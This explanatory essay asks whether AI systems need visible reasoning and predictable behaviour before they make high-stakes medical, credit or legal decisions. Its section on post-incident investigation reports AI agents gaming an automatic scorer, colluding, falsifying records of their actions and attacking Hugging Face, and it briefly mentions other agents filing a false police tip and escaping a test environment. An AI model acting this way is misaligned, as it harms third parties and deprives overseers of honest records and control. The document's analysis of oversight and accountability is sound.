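# Visible Reasoning and Predictable Behaviour as Conditions for Trusting AI with High-Stakes Decisions

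## What the requirement says and which decisions it covers

Some researchers would let an AI system make, or heavily shape, a decision with serious consequences only if its reasoning is visible and its behaviour is predictable. Visible reasoning means a record of how the system reached its output that a competent person can read and follow. Predictable behaviour means that people can correctly anticipate what the system will do in each case, including cases nobody has tested. The debate developed around statistical models in medicine, lending and criminal justice, and has since moved on to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Many of these models now write out some working before they answer.

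### A model that decides who gets a hospital bed

In the mid-1990s, a project spanning several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit patients with a high predicted risk and treat the others at home. Caruana's slides *Transparent ML* (2017) describe the treatment for low-risk patients as antibiotics and instructions to call if they don't feel better. Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died, and records 46 facts about each, such as age, heart rate and blood tests.

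The most accurate models in the 1990s study were neural networks, which pass their input through layers of learned numbers that people can't read as rules. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weighted score for each fact about the patient. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The project still did not use the neural networks on patients. Another method, which produces readable if-then rules, had learned from the data that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But it would have been dangerous to use the rule to decide who could safely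 go home.

The team knew several ways to fix how the neural networks handled asthma, but it had no good way to find out what similar patterns the networks had learned, perhaps about pregnant women, who may also get aggressive treatment. So it chose logistic regression, where the asthma weight was a single number that anyone could see and change.

If such a model admits a patient needlessly, the stay costs money and exposes the patient to the risks of being in hospital, but a doctor can end it the next morning. If it wrongly sends a patient home, the patient may die because of an error by a model they did not choose. A core decision is one like this, where errors have serious consequences, are hard to reverse and often fall on people who did not choose the system. All three features come in degrees, so the category has no sharp boundary.

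The same model can carry low or high stakes depending on the decision it is used for. *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage* (Dave, Robert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which emergency patients will be admitted to hospital, right after they are first sorted by urgency. It was built using 526,145 visits to two Montreal hospitals, about 17.4% of which ended in admission. The model correctly identifies 67% of the patients who are admitted and 86% of those who are not. In 1,000 such visits, it would flag about 117 of the 174 admitted patients and miss the other 57, and it would also flag about 116 patients who are not admitted. Dave and colleagues intend the model for planning, where a miss means that a bed is prepared late. If a hospital used the same output to decide whom to admit, those 57 patients would be sent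 home when doctors would have admitted them.

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* points out that an insurer would be right to rely on even the asthma pattern when setting premiums and reserves, because the insurer only needs to know who actually dies.

Outside medicine, the usual examples are bail, loans, hiring and donor organs. *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) describes high-stakes situations as those where a mistake would dramatically affect people's lives or wellbeing, and uses kidney allocation as a test case. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to be able to say why they turned an applicant down, as INSEAD Knowledge notes. In July, Friesen (2026) reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that Canadian banks and insurers had less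 than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. Yet banks expect AI to make key credit, treasury and risk decisions on its own, according to research by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft described in Gibson's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). SAS and Microsoft sell such systems, which is a reason to discount the finding somewhat.

### How a large language model gets from a question to an answer

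The pneumonia networks took in 46 facts and returned one risk, whereas a large language model takes in text and returns text. The model consists mainly of a huge collection of learned numbers called weights, which stay the same once training ends. The software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which combines them with its own weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they differ with every input. The top of the stack produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the whole stack again, so each pass yields roughly one word.

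A model's internals are its weights and activations. A developer can print out all of them, but will get billions of numbers without the model's reasons for its decisions.

Within a pass, information travels only from lower layers to higher ones. If layer 60 produces an intermediate result that needs more work from layer 5, the model can send it back only by writing it into a token, which the next pass reads in at the bottom. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the written text as the model's working memory. In a model with 80 layers, one pass allows at most 80 steps of computation in sequence. Writing out a thousand tokens of reasoning raises that limit to about 80,000.

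Researchers call this written working the chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce it before answering. Given a triage note about a 58-year-old asthmatic with a fever and low blood oxygen, a reasoning model might write that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, then that the oxygen reading is worrying, then "admit". By the time it produces "admit", the two earlier remarks are part of its input, just as the note is.

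Korbak and colleagues conclude from this that current models have to use the chain of thought for sufficiently hard tasks, and that people can by default understand what it contains. Much of the present debate rests on this conclusion. Korbak and colleagues also caution that some of the relevant reasoning may not appear in the chain of thought, that easy tasks may not require written reasoning, and that designs that pass data through the same layers several times between words would weaken the guarantee.

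Reinforcement learning shapes the working. A model attempts a problem with a checkable answer many times, writing different working each time, and a scoring procedure checks only the final answer. Training then adjusts the weights to make whole texts that ended in a right answer, including their working, more probable. In the pure form of this method, nobody scores the working, and it changes only through its contribution to rewarded answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likens the result to a private space for thinking without punishment. The reward therefore does not push the working to look good to a reader or to stay readable. Its readability comes from the model's earlier training on human text, and Korbak and colleagues warn that much heavier reinforcement learning could reduce it.

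### The argument

With these pieces in place, the case for the two conditions runs as follows.

1. People should leave a core decision only to a system that they have good grounds to rely on.
2. Good grounds require seeing why the system decides as it does.
3. Good grounds also require being able to anticipate how the system will behave.
4. Large language models can supply both, chiefly through their chain of thought.

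Conclusion: people may use large language models for core decisions only if the models do supply both.

The first premise is about whether people have grounds to trust a system, which is different from whether the system is reliable. The pneumonia networks may have been perfectly safe apart from how they handled asthma, but nobody could tell, and on this argument that is enough reason not to use them in hospitals.

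The conclusion already follows from the first three premises. The claim about chains of thought, if true, means that large models could meet the requirement. If it is false, the same reasoning becomes a case for keeping them out of core decisions altogether. Two people who accept the first three premises can therefore still give a hospital opposite advice if they disagree about chains of thought.

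"Only if" also means that the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The if-then system from the 1990s was readable, and anyone could predict how it would rate an asthmatic's risk, but that rating was too low. It met both conditions and was still unfit for use. Visible reasoning made it possible to catch the error, but someone who knew medicine still had to read the rule and object.

The usual argument about chains of thought skips a step between explaining an answer and predicting behaviour on untested cases. A model produces a chain of thought when it runs on a case. At best, the chain shows how the model reached that answer (how truly it does so is the question of its faithfulness). It does not directly show what the model will do with the next patient. OpenAI found that a monitor, a second system that watches the first, is much better at inferring properties of a model's behaviour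 in almost every setting when it reads the chain of thought than when it sees only actions and outputs. This supports the usefulness of visible reasoning, but it concerns runs that have already produced some text.

### Visible and predictable are different things

Visible reasoning does not necessarily make behaviour predictable, but writers on trustworthy AI often treat the two as one condition. *What explainable AI is*, on the OECD's AI policy site, lists predictability among the marks of trustworthy AI and then adds that "trust is built on understanding", as if one led to the other.

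| | People can anticipate the behaviour | People cannot anticipate the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning visible** | Logistic regression for pneumonia: the weights are there to read, so a doctor can work out any patient's score in advance | A language model that writes out its triage reasoning but changes its choice when one label appears in the record |
| **Reasoning not visible** | A decision model that sorts routine support tickets: it gives a category and no working, yet staff can tell where a plain refund request will go | The 1990s neural networks: nobody could read them, or say what they would do with a pregnant patient |

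The language model in the table comes from an experiment at UT Southwestern Medical Center, reported in Alexander (2026), *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. Philip Jarrett and colleagues used real emergency records to pair patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. They asked several models to choose whom to see first, then added one detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate. A note about frequent emergency department visits changed the choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status, which earlier research had raised concerns about, caused no consistent harmful shift. An informed observer could therefore have expected bias where there was no consistent effect and missed it where there was one. Results also varied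 considerably between models. The experiment measured choices, so it does not show whether someone reading a model's written reasoning would have noticed the label's influence. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* likewise cautions that framing and prompt wording can sway such models' clinical decisions.

Mathematics has cleaner examples of a visible process with unforeseeable results. One starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). A schoolchild can follow every step. But two starting values that differ only in the tenth decimal place give unrelated results after about 35 rounds, so nobody who has measured the starting value with ordinary precision can predict the value that far ahead.

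Decision models, the example of hidden but foreseeable behaviour, are a recent product. Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*, describes them as language models that skip the working and return an answer in a fixed format with a probability. TypeSafe AI makes Jev, Cloudflare and OpenAI offer rivals, and Microsoft joined them in October 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*. Rao recommends decision models for tasks such as sorting tickets, but warns that a bare true or false can mislead on critical questions.

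The same kind of model belongs in a different cell of the table when its task is harder. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 such models on medical triage. The best got 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases right. On the narrower question of whether a case was an emergency, the best model could decide for about half of users if one accepted a 5% error margin. A hospital could plan around a figure like that, but it would not know which patients the errors would affect, and the argument requires behaviour to be predictable in the individual case.

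### Strong and weak versions

The argument as written is the strong version, which makes each condition necessary. A system that lacks either one stays out of core decisions, however good its test results. The weak version treats both conditions as evidence. Reasoning that looks sound raises confidence, a visible flaw or a surprising output lowers it, and people weigh all this along with trial results and the quality of the human alternative. A system that has done very well in a large trial but shows none of its reasoning would be excluded under the strong version, but the trial might be enough under the weak one.

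Holding to the strong version may harm patients. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and projected that AI-assisted triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. These projections rest on assumptions, and the review concludes that the tools need prospective testing before routine use. But if the figures are roughly right, a hospital that turned down such a tool only because nobody could read its reasoning would miss some critically ill patients the tool would have caught. The weak version avoids that harm but is vague on how much evidence is enough. One form of this question, which Korbak and colleagues list as still open, is when a chain of thought is monitorable enough for safety to rest on it.

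Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the best-known defender of the strong view, at least for visibility. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, she holds that trusting a prediction requires understanding all the computations behind it, and she wants simpler, readable models for high-stakes decisions. Korbak and colleagues and OpenAI take the weak view that reading the chain of thought is one imperfect safeguard, to use alongside others. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) comes closest to the position that nobody can meet the demand. It argues mathematically that being accurate and trusted is in fundamental tension with reasoning as well as a human does, whether the trust comes from proofs, testing or both.

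## Why decision-makers might need to see the reasoning

The argument's second premise is that people have good grounds to rely on a system only if they can see why it decides as it does. Four arguments support this premise, each concerning a different group: the experts who check a model before anyone uses it, the people who make decisions with its help, the people those decisions affect, and the people who investigate when something goes wrong.

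These groups do not all need to see the same thing. A hospital with a pneumonia model could keep a log of what the system did, such as estimating a patient's risk of death at 4% at 14:10 and recommending that she be sent home. It could also keep the reasons for that recommendation, for instance that she is young and her blood oxygen is normal. Or it could have the mechanism, the full calculation that determines what the model would do with any patient. Even a complete log may contain no reasons, and the reasons given may not match the mechanism, however convincing they sound.

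### Errors that raise the test score

Developers usually train a model on some of their cases and test it on the rest. The pneumonia dataset that Caruana and colleagues reused had 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. A model that does well on the test patients has learned patterns that hold beyond its training cases. The asthma pattern was one of these, so the test could not expose it.

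The 46 facts about each patient covered medical history, a physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They did not include what the hospital did next, so the dataset omits the intensive care that kept asthmatics alive. A model trained on this data therefore attributes the effect of that care to asthma. According to Caruana's slides, asthmatics also tend to seek help sooner.

Suppose 5 in 100 asthmatics die when they get intensive care, and 20 in 100 would die at home. The model learns a risk of 5% from patients who got intensive care. The asthmatics in the test set got the same care at the same hospitals, so about 5% of them died too, and the prediction counts as correct. A model that predicted 20% would get a worse score. But if the hospital sends asthmatics home because of the 5% prediction, they lose intensive care and their risk rises to 20%.

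One argument for making a model's reasoning visible is that some dangerous errors raise its test score. The score measures how well predictions match recorded outcomes, which depend partly on how people handled the cases. A model that takes over the decision changes how cases are handled, so predictions that match the records can lead to dangerous decisions. To find these errors, someone who knows the field has to look at what the model has learned.

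A hospital could also look for such errors by sending some asthmatics home at random and seeing how many die, but Caruana and colleagues point out that experiments of this sort are usually unethical. The 1990s team could also have given the neural network pairs of patients who differed only in asthma and compared the two risks. That test requires no insight into the network, but it finds only the errors that somebody thinks to look for. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, another system learned a rule about asthma one night, and the team took it to the doctors at the next project meeting. The team thought to ask about asthma because that system had printed the rule, and nothing similar prompted them to ask about pregnancy.

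The fear of further hidden patterns was reasonable. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable model on the same patients, it assigned a lower risk to people with chronic lung disease and to people with a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but they had not yet confirmed it. The model also assigned a lower risk to patients whose blood urea nitrogen nobody had measured, probably because doctors tend not to order that test for people who look healthy. The missing test helps predict risk under current practice, but it would stop helping if the hospital began ordering the test for everyone.

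This argument requires decision-makers to see the model's mechanism, or at least a summary of it that covers all patients. A log would show thousands of accurate predictions. Reasons for individual predictions would help only if a reviewer happened to read those for a patient with asthma, and they explicitly listed asthma as a sign of lower risk. The mechanism, or even a summary of it, is hard to extract from a model with billions of weights. However, a few experts can check it before anyone uses the model, so it does not have to make sense to patients or to a busy doctor.

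### The person who signs off

In most high-stakes decisions, a person has the last word and answers for the result. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026, *Minds and Machines*) uses this fact to answer philosophers who hold that a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation. Like them, it focuses on outcomes. A patient, for example, needs the final decision to be right. A person who sees only the system's output often can't tell when to follow it, and so follows it too rarely or too often. A more accurate system therefore does not reliably lead to more accurate decisions.

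Experiments have found both failures. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) paid people extra for correctly judging whether hotel reviews were fake. After giving an initial answer, people saw the answer of a system that was right 86% of the time and could change their own. Accuracy was 55.5% without the system's help and 53.9% with it. When the system disagreed with them, people kept their own answer 72% of the time, which explains why the system helped so little, but not why accuracy fell slightly.

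Too much trust can do as much damage as too little. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests that they had stopped checking. In another study, by Candelon and colleagues (2023), consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem did 23% worse than those who worked alone. A short training session on the tool widened the gap, from 16% for untrained consultants to 29% for trained ones. GPT-4 is long out of date and a current model might well solve the problem, but people could hand over their judgement in the same way to any model that still makes some mistakes.

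Whether explanations would help is less clear. Researchers have often shown people which inputs counted most, or examples of how a different input would have changed the answer, and their decisions have hardly improved. Buijsman replies that these explanations also left people no better at predicting what the system would do with new cases. On this view, they explained nothing, so we can learn little from the experiments about what real understanding would achieve. That is a fair reading, but it implies that the common methods of explanation do not provide the understanding the argument requires.

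The evidence that explanations help comes from a handful of studies. In a few of them, researchers designed explanations that made the system's answers easier to check, and people relied on the system less blindly. Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that offered answers with or without explanations. People who got no explanations relied on the chatbot more, and continued to after its accuracy dropped.

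Nobody can yet properly explain the output of a large opaque model, so strictly requiring such explanations would keep these models out of core decisions altogether. Buijsman requires only that people be able to explain the final decision. On this account, opaque systems may support the person who makes the decision but should not largely replace that person. Systems whose output is the decision, or close to it, should be avoided because they leave the human to check answers with no means of doing so.

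Buijsman gives three examples of a better division of labour:

- **Sepsis.** Instead of predicting whether a patient has sepsis, a tool suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would help to decide between them. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results that doctors already know how to read.
- **Breast cancer screening.** In a Swedish trial, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and a woman went for further tests if either of them flagged it. This took less work than the usual two radiologists and also improved the detection of cancer.
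- **Health insurance.** A system pays out the claims that it scores highly and passes the rest to an employee, who does not see the score. Every refusal therefore comes from a person who can explain it.

A hospital could copy the insurer by letting an opaque model admit pneumonia patients on its own and leaving everyone else to a doctor who doesn't see the model's score. The model might waste beds, but it could not send an asthmatic home. The arrangement works because one of the two errors is much less harmful than the other. It would not work for donor kidneys, because giving a kidney to one patient means withholding it from another.

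On this argument, the person deciding needs a reason for the case at hand that they can check against the patient. The model's full mechanism would be no use at the bedside. In the arrangements Buijsman recommends, the doctor or employee supplies the reason, and the model's reasoning can stay hidden. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results in practice, despite these difficulties, then outcomes give no reason to reject it. So the argument supports the weak version of the requirement, in which visibility is one kind of evidence, better than it supports the strong one.

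### The right to contest a decision

Someone who loses a loan or a hospital bed because of an error should have a chance to get it corrected. Access to the data is enough to find an error such as an old address, but when the facts are right and the conclusion does not follow from them, the person needs to know the reasoning to dispute it. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh calls this an interest in informed self-advocacy, which includes presenting one's own case, planning around the rules and getting mistakes corrected. People have this interest even if their objections do not make decisions more accurate on average.

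Some of this need can be met without explaining any individual decision. A lender could publish what its system is meant to achieve, how often it makes mistakes and which groups it treats worse, and people could then object to the system as a whole. As Buijsman notes, this does not help an applicant who accepts the system but thinks it got her case wrong.

European law gives people some rights to understand and challenge automated decisions, mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the cases of contract and consent, the organisation must still let the person ask for a human to step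 in, give their point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, also mentions an explanation, but Article 22 does not, and recitals are not binding. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether all this gives people a right to an explanation of the particular decision made about them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) largely settled the matter in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that certain social and demographic data had counted equally towards her score. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough,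 but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again.

The Vienna court asked an expert what information the company had to give CK. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the company's information was accurate. For a simple scoring formula, this information comes close to describing the full mechanism.

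The CJEU instead held that a person is entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her was made, and that it must enable her to "understand and challenge" that decision. According to the Swiss site datenrecht.ch, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* describes the duty as explaining the procedure and principles applied in practice. If the company claims trade secrets, it must show the material to the authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers. The judgment also suggests that it could be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data about her.

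In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had already made it harder for lenders to escape these duties by having an employee approve whatever the score recommends, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

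The EU's AI Act adds two provisions for high-risk systems, which include those used for credit scoring, hiring and emergency triage. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, which helps a loan officer more than an applicant. Article 86 lets anyone, such as a loan applicant, who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on such a system ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

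An EU amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It is less clear how the delay affects Article 86, which is in a different chapter of the Act. But the right it grants depends on the rules about what counts as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

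None of this law entitles an applicant to the full mechanism, and under the CJEU's ruling, a company that only handed over its formula would not have explained anything. But the GDPR requires an explanation to be intelligible and to state the principles the company applied in practice. Suppose a lender lets a language model refuse an applicant and then has it write a rationale. If the rationale has nothing to do with what produced the refusal, the lender has not met the standard, however sensible the text sounds. Article 86 looks easier to satisfy, because a loan officer who reached an independent judgement could truthfully state the main elements of the decision without knowing how the model worked.

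To contest a decision, a person needs a reason for it, and under the GDPR that reason must accurately reflect how the decision was made. With a traditional credit scorecard, anyone who knows the points for each factor can write that reason. With a large language model, a lender could try to rely on the chain of thought, if it accurately describes how the model reached its decision. The lender could also rerun the model with a higher income or a different address and report how the result changed. Reruns don't require access to the model's reasoning, but each one shows the applicant only the effect of the change the lender tried.

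### Finding out what happened after harm

After an accident or an attack, people want to know who is responsible and how to prevent the next one. An AI system may have done the harmful thing because it misread an instruction, because a tool failed or because it was deliberately getting round a rule, and each cause calls for a different remedy. A log of its actions may fit all three explanations. Reasoning that the system wrote down at the time can help investigators tell them apart. In *Loss of Oversight*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues count investigating incidents as a main part of overseeing AI, alongside auditing models before release and monitoring them in use.

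In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, on security exercises. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

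Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. The researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and unedited chain of thought.

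The chains of thought showed why the agents broke into Hugging Face. Many of the exercises were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and many agents were already confident that theirs was. They reasoned mostly about how to fool the automatic scorer, and they went into Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. From their actions alone, one might guess that they wanted to steal the answers to their exercises. The chains of thought also showed that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway, partly to help the others. OpenAI can repair the broken exercises, but that would not change the agents' readiness to join an attack they had recognised as wrong.

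The chains of thought may also have been more trustworthy than the log. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, because they expected the scorer to read it. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agent had falsified, although all the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments. The agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why, but they suggest that agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading their chains of thought because OpenAI tries to avoid training on them. At least one agent that had just tested a falsified action remarked in its reasoning that the output was not the real one. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that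 Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece the incident together.

No person read most of this material, however. Any single passage might count as visible reasoning, but many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the whole record was too long for three people to read. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it gave a malicious change an innocent description. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the AI analysis was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand, according to Fortune's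 *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the AI readers had misled them on purpose.

Wijk and colleagues also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. The company chose the period under investigation, agreed the questions with them and limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought. They praise its openness and state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what they note. Another company might be less open. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep.

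*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare in November, argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. It places the Hugging Face attack in a series of incidents from several companies. OpenAI agents had attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment and hacked several companies. O'Keefe and Winter call the Hugging Face attack a "conspiracy", a criminal charge that depends on intent when the defendants are human. If agents left no readable reasoning, investigators would lose their most direct evidence of anything comparable to intent.

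*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) gives a reason to think that the law could cope without access to an AI system's reasoning. Courts cannot see into anyone's mind. They infer intent from conduct, or hold one party responsible for what another did, as they do with employers and employees. Gervais and Nay argue that doctrines of this kind already let courts attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable people or companies. In the Hugging Face case, nobody needed a chain of thought to establish that the agents were OpenAI's.

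Courts could probably assign responsibility from an accurate log. To find the cause, investigators also need the model's reasons, though not the mechanism behind them. Those reasons must date from the time of the events, because an account the model writes afterwards may have little to do with why it acted. Chains of thought can also matter for responsibility, because they bear on what the company could have known. On 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, the agents started discussing how to cheat the scorer, and they did so in plain text on OpenAI's own systems.

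## Trusting a system without seeing its reasoning

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Trials and long experience gave them good grounds to prescribe both drugs. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue that the same sort of evidence can justify relying on a model even if nobody can see why it decides as it does.

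### Treatments that nobody could explain

London suggests that people expect experts to explain themselves because they have fields like structural engineering in mind. An engineer knows nearly all the causes that affect whether a bridge stands, and can predict how a design will behave. Medical knowledge of causes is far less complete, so the result of a careful trial is often more reliable than the theory that led to the treatment.

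Several treatments turned out to be bad even though the reasoning behind them was persuasive and competent people could read and follow it. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials showed that they were wrong. Researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, but stopped the trial early because those people developed more cancer and died more often than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although competent people could follow the reasoning for those too.

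Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. Patients in a clinic tend to differ from patients in trials, for example by being older or having several illnesses, so a doctor adjusts the treatment using a sense of which factors tend to occur together. The doctor may be unable to explain that sense, and nobody has measured its accuracy. Researchers can at least run a model on thousands of cases and count its mistakes. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless patients get something in return for the lost accuracy.

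London wants regulators to approve a model only for the particular decision on which somebody has tested it, just as they approve a drug for particular conditions. On this view, the asthma error came from using a model for a decision that nobody had validated. A good test score would not be enough to justify trusting a model. Developers would try it on data from several places and look for the conditions under which it fails. They would then run a prospective trial, which follows patients from the moment a hospital starts acting on the model's advice, and compare the results with ordinary care. The hospital would keep auditing the model afterwards.

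A prospective trial can expose errors that raise a model's test score. If the model wrongly sends patients home during the trial, any resulting deaths count against it. The comparison with drugs is weaker in another respect. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule every year, but developers often replace or retrain their models, and each new version starts without a record of its own.

### Trust in a process that is usually right

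Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add a theory of knowledge, which they call computational reliabilism, to London's argument about medical practice. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain that process. For example, most people have good reason to trust what they see without knowing how vision works.

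Durán and Jongsma imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that hospital staff have good reason to believe a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable, meaning that it gets doses right most of the time. An unreliable system could also produce a run of good results by luck, but under their definition its next results are less likely to be trustworthy than a reliable system's.

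Staff need evidence that dose-AI is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four kinds from earlier work on computer simulations, none of which requires anyone to follow the calculation. Developers can compare the system's output with known solutions and experimental data. They can vary their modelling assumptions to see whether a result reflects the disease or is an artefact of the model. They can look at how well similar systems have worked in the past, and they can ask experts to judge the results. Durán and Jongsma give the most weight to expert judgement because medicine depends so heavily on it.

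Durán and Jongsma also argue that making an algorithm transparent does not solve the problem of whether to trust it. Suppose a second program produces a heat map meant to show which parts of a scan led the first program to diagnose cancer. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the heat map. If the second program is also too complex to follow, the doctor is relying on another opaque program. This is a good argument against separate explaining programs, but it does not apply to a model that people can read directly, such as the logistic regression for pneumonia. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent. They present reliabilism as a view that does not require transparency, but later list transparency as evidence and call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque system is reliable.

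A justified belief in an algorithm's result also does not settle what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that reliably detects a premature baby's raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors who accept the algorithm's estimate can still disagree about the safest response. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result, and that doctors should keep making the decision.

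Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma name two recurring worries: whether reliabilism can replace transparency, and whether reliability is enough for trust. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a later review of the wider debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. So even people who reject the demand for visible reasoning often don't support letting an opaque system make a core decision by itself.

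### Explanations that mislead

Lawmakers who want AI systems to explain themselves often mean post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) argues that the law should not require such explanations because they do not give the real reasons for a decision.

One paper describes an invented law school that chooses its students by algorithm, using only their undergraduate grade average, out of 4, and their score on the LSAT, an entrance test with a maximum of 180. On made-up data for 150 students, a simple weighted sum of the two numbers makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The school prefers the network, but cannot say how much each number counts in the network's decisions. When a rejected applicant asks why, the school fits a weighted sum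 to the network's behaviour and gives her that as the explanation.

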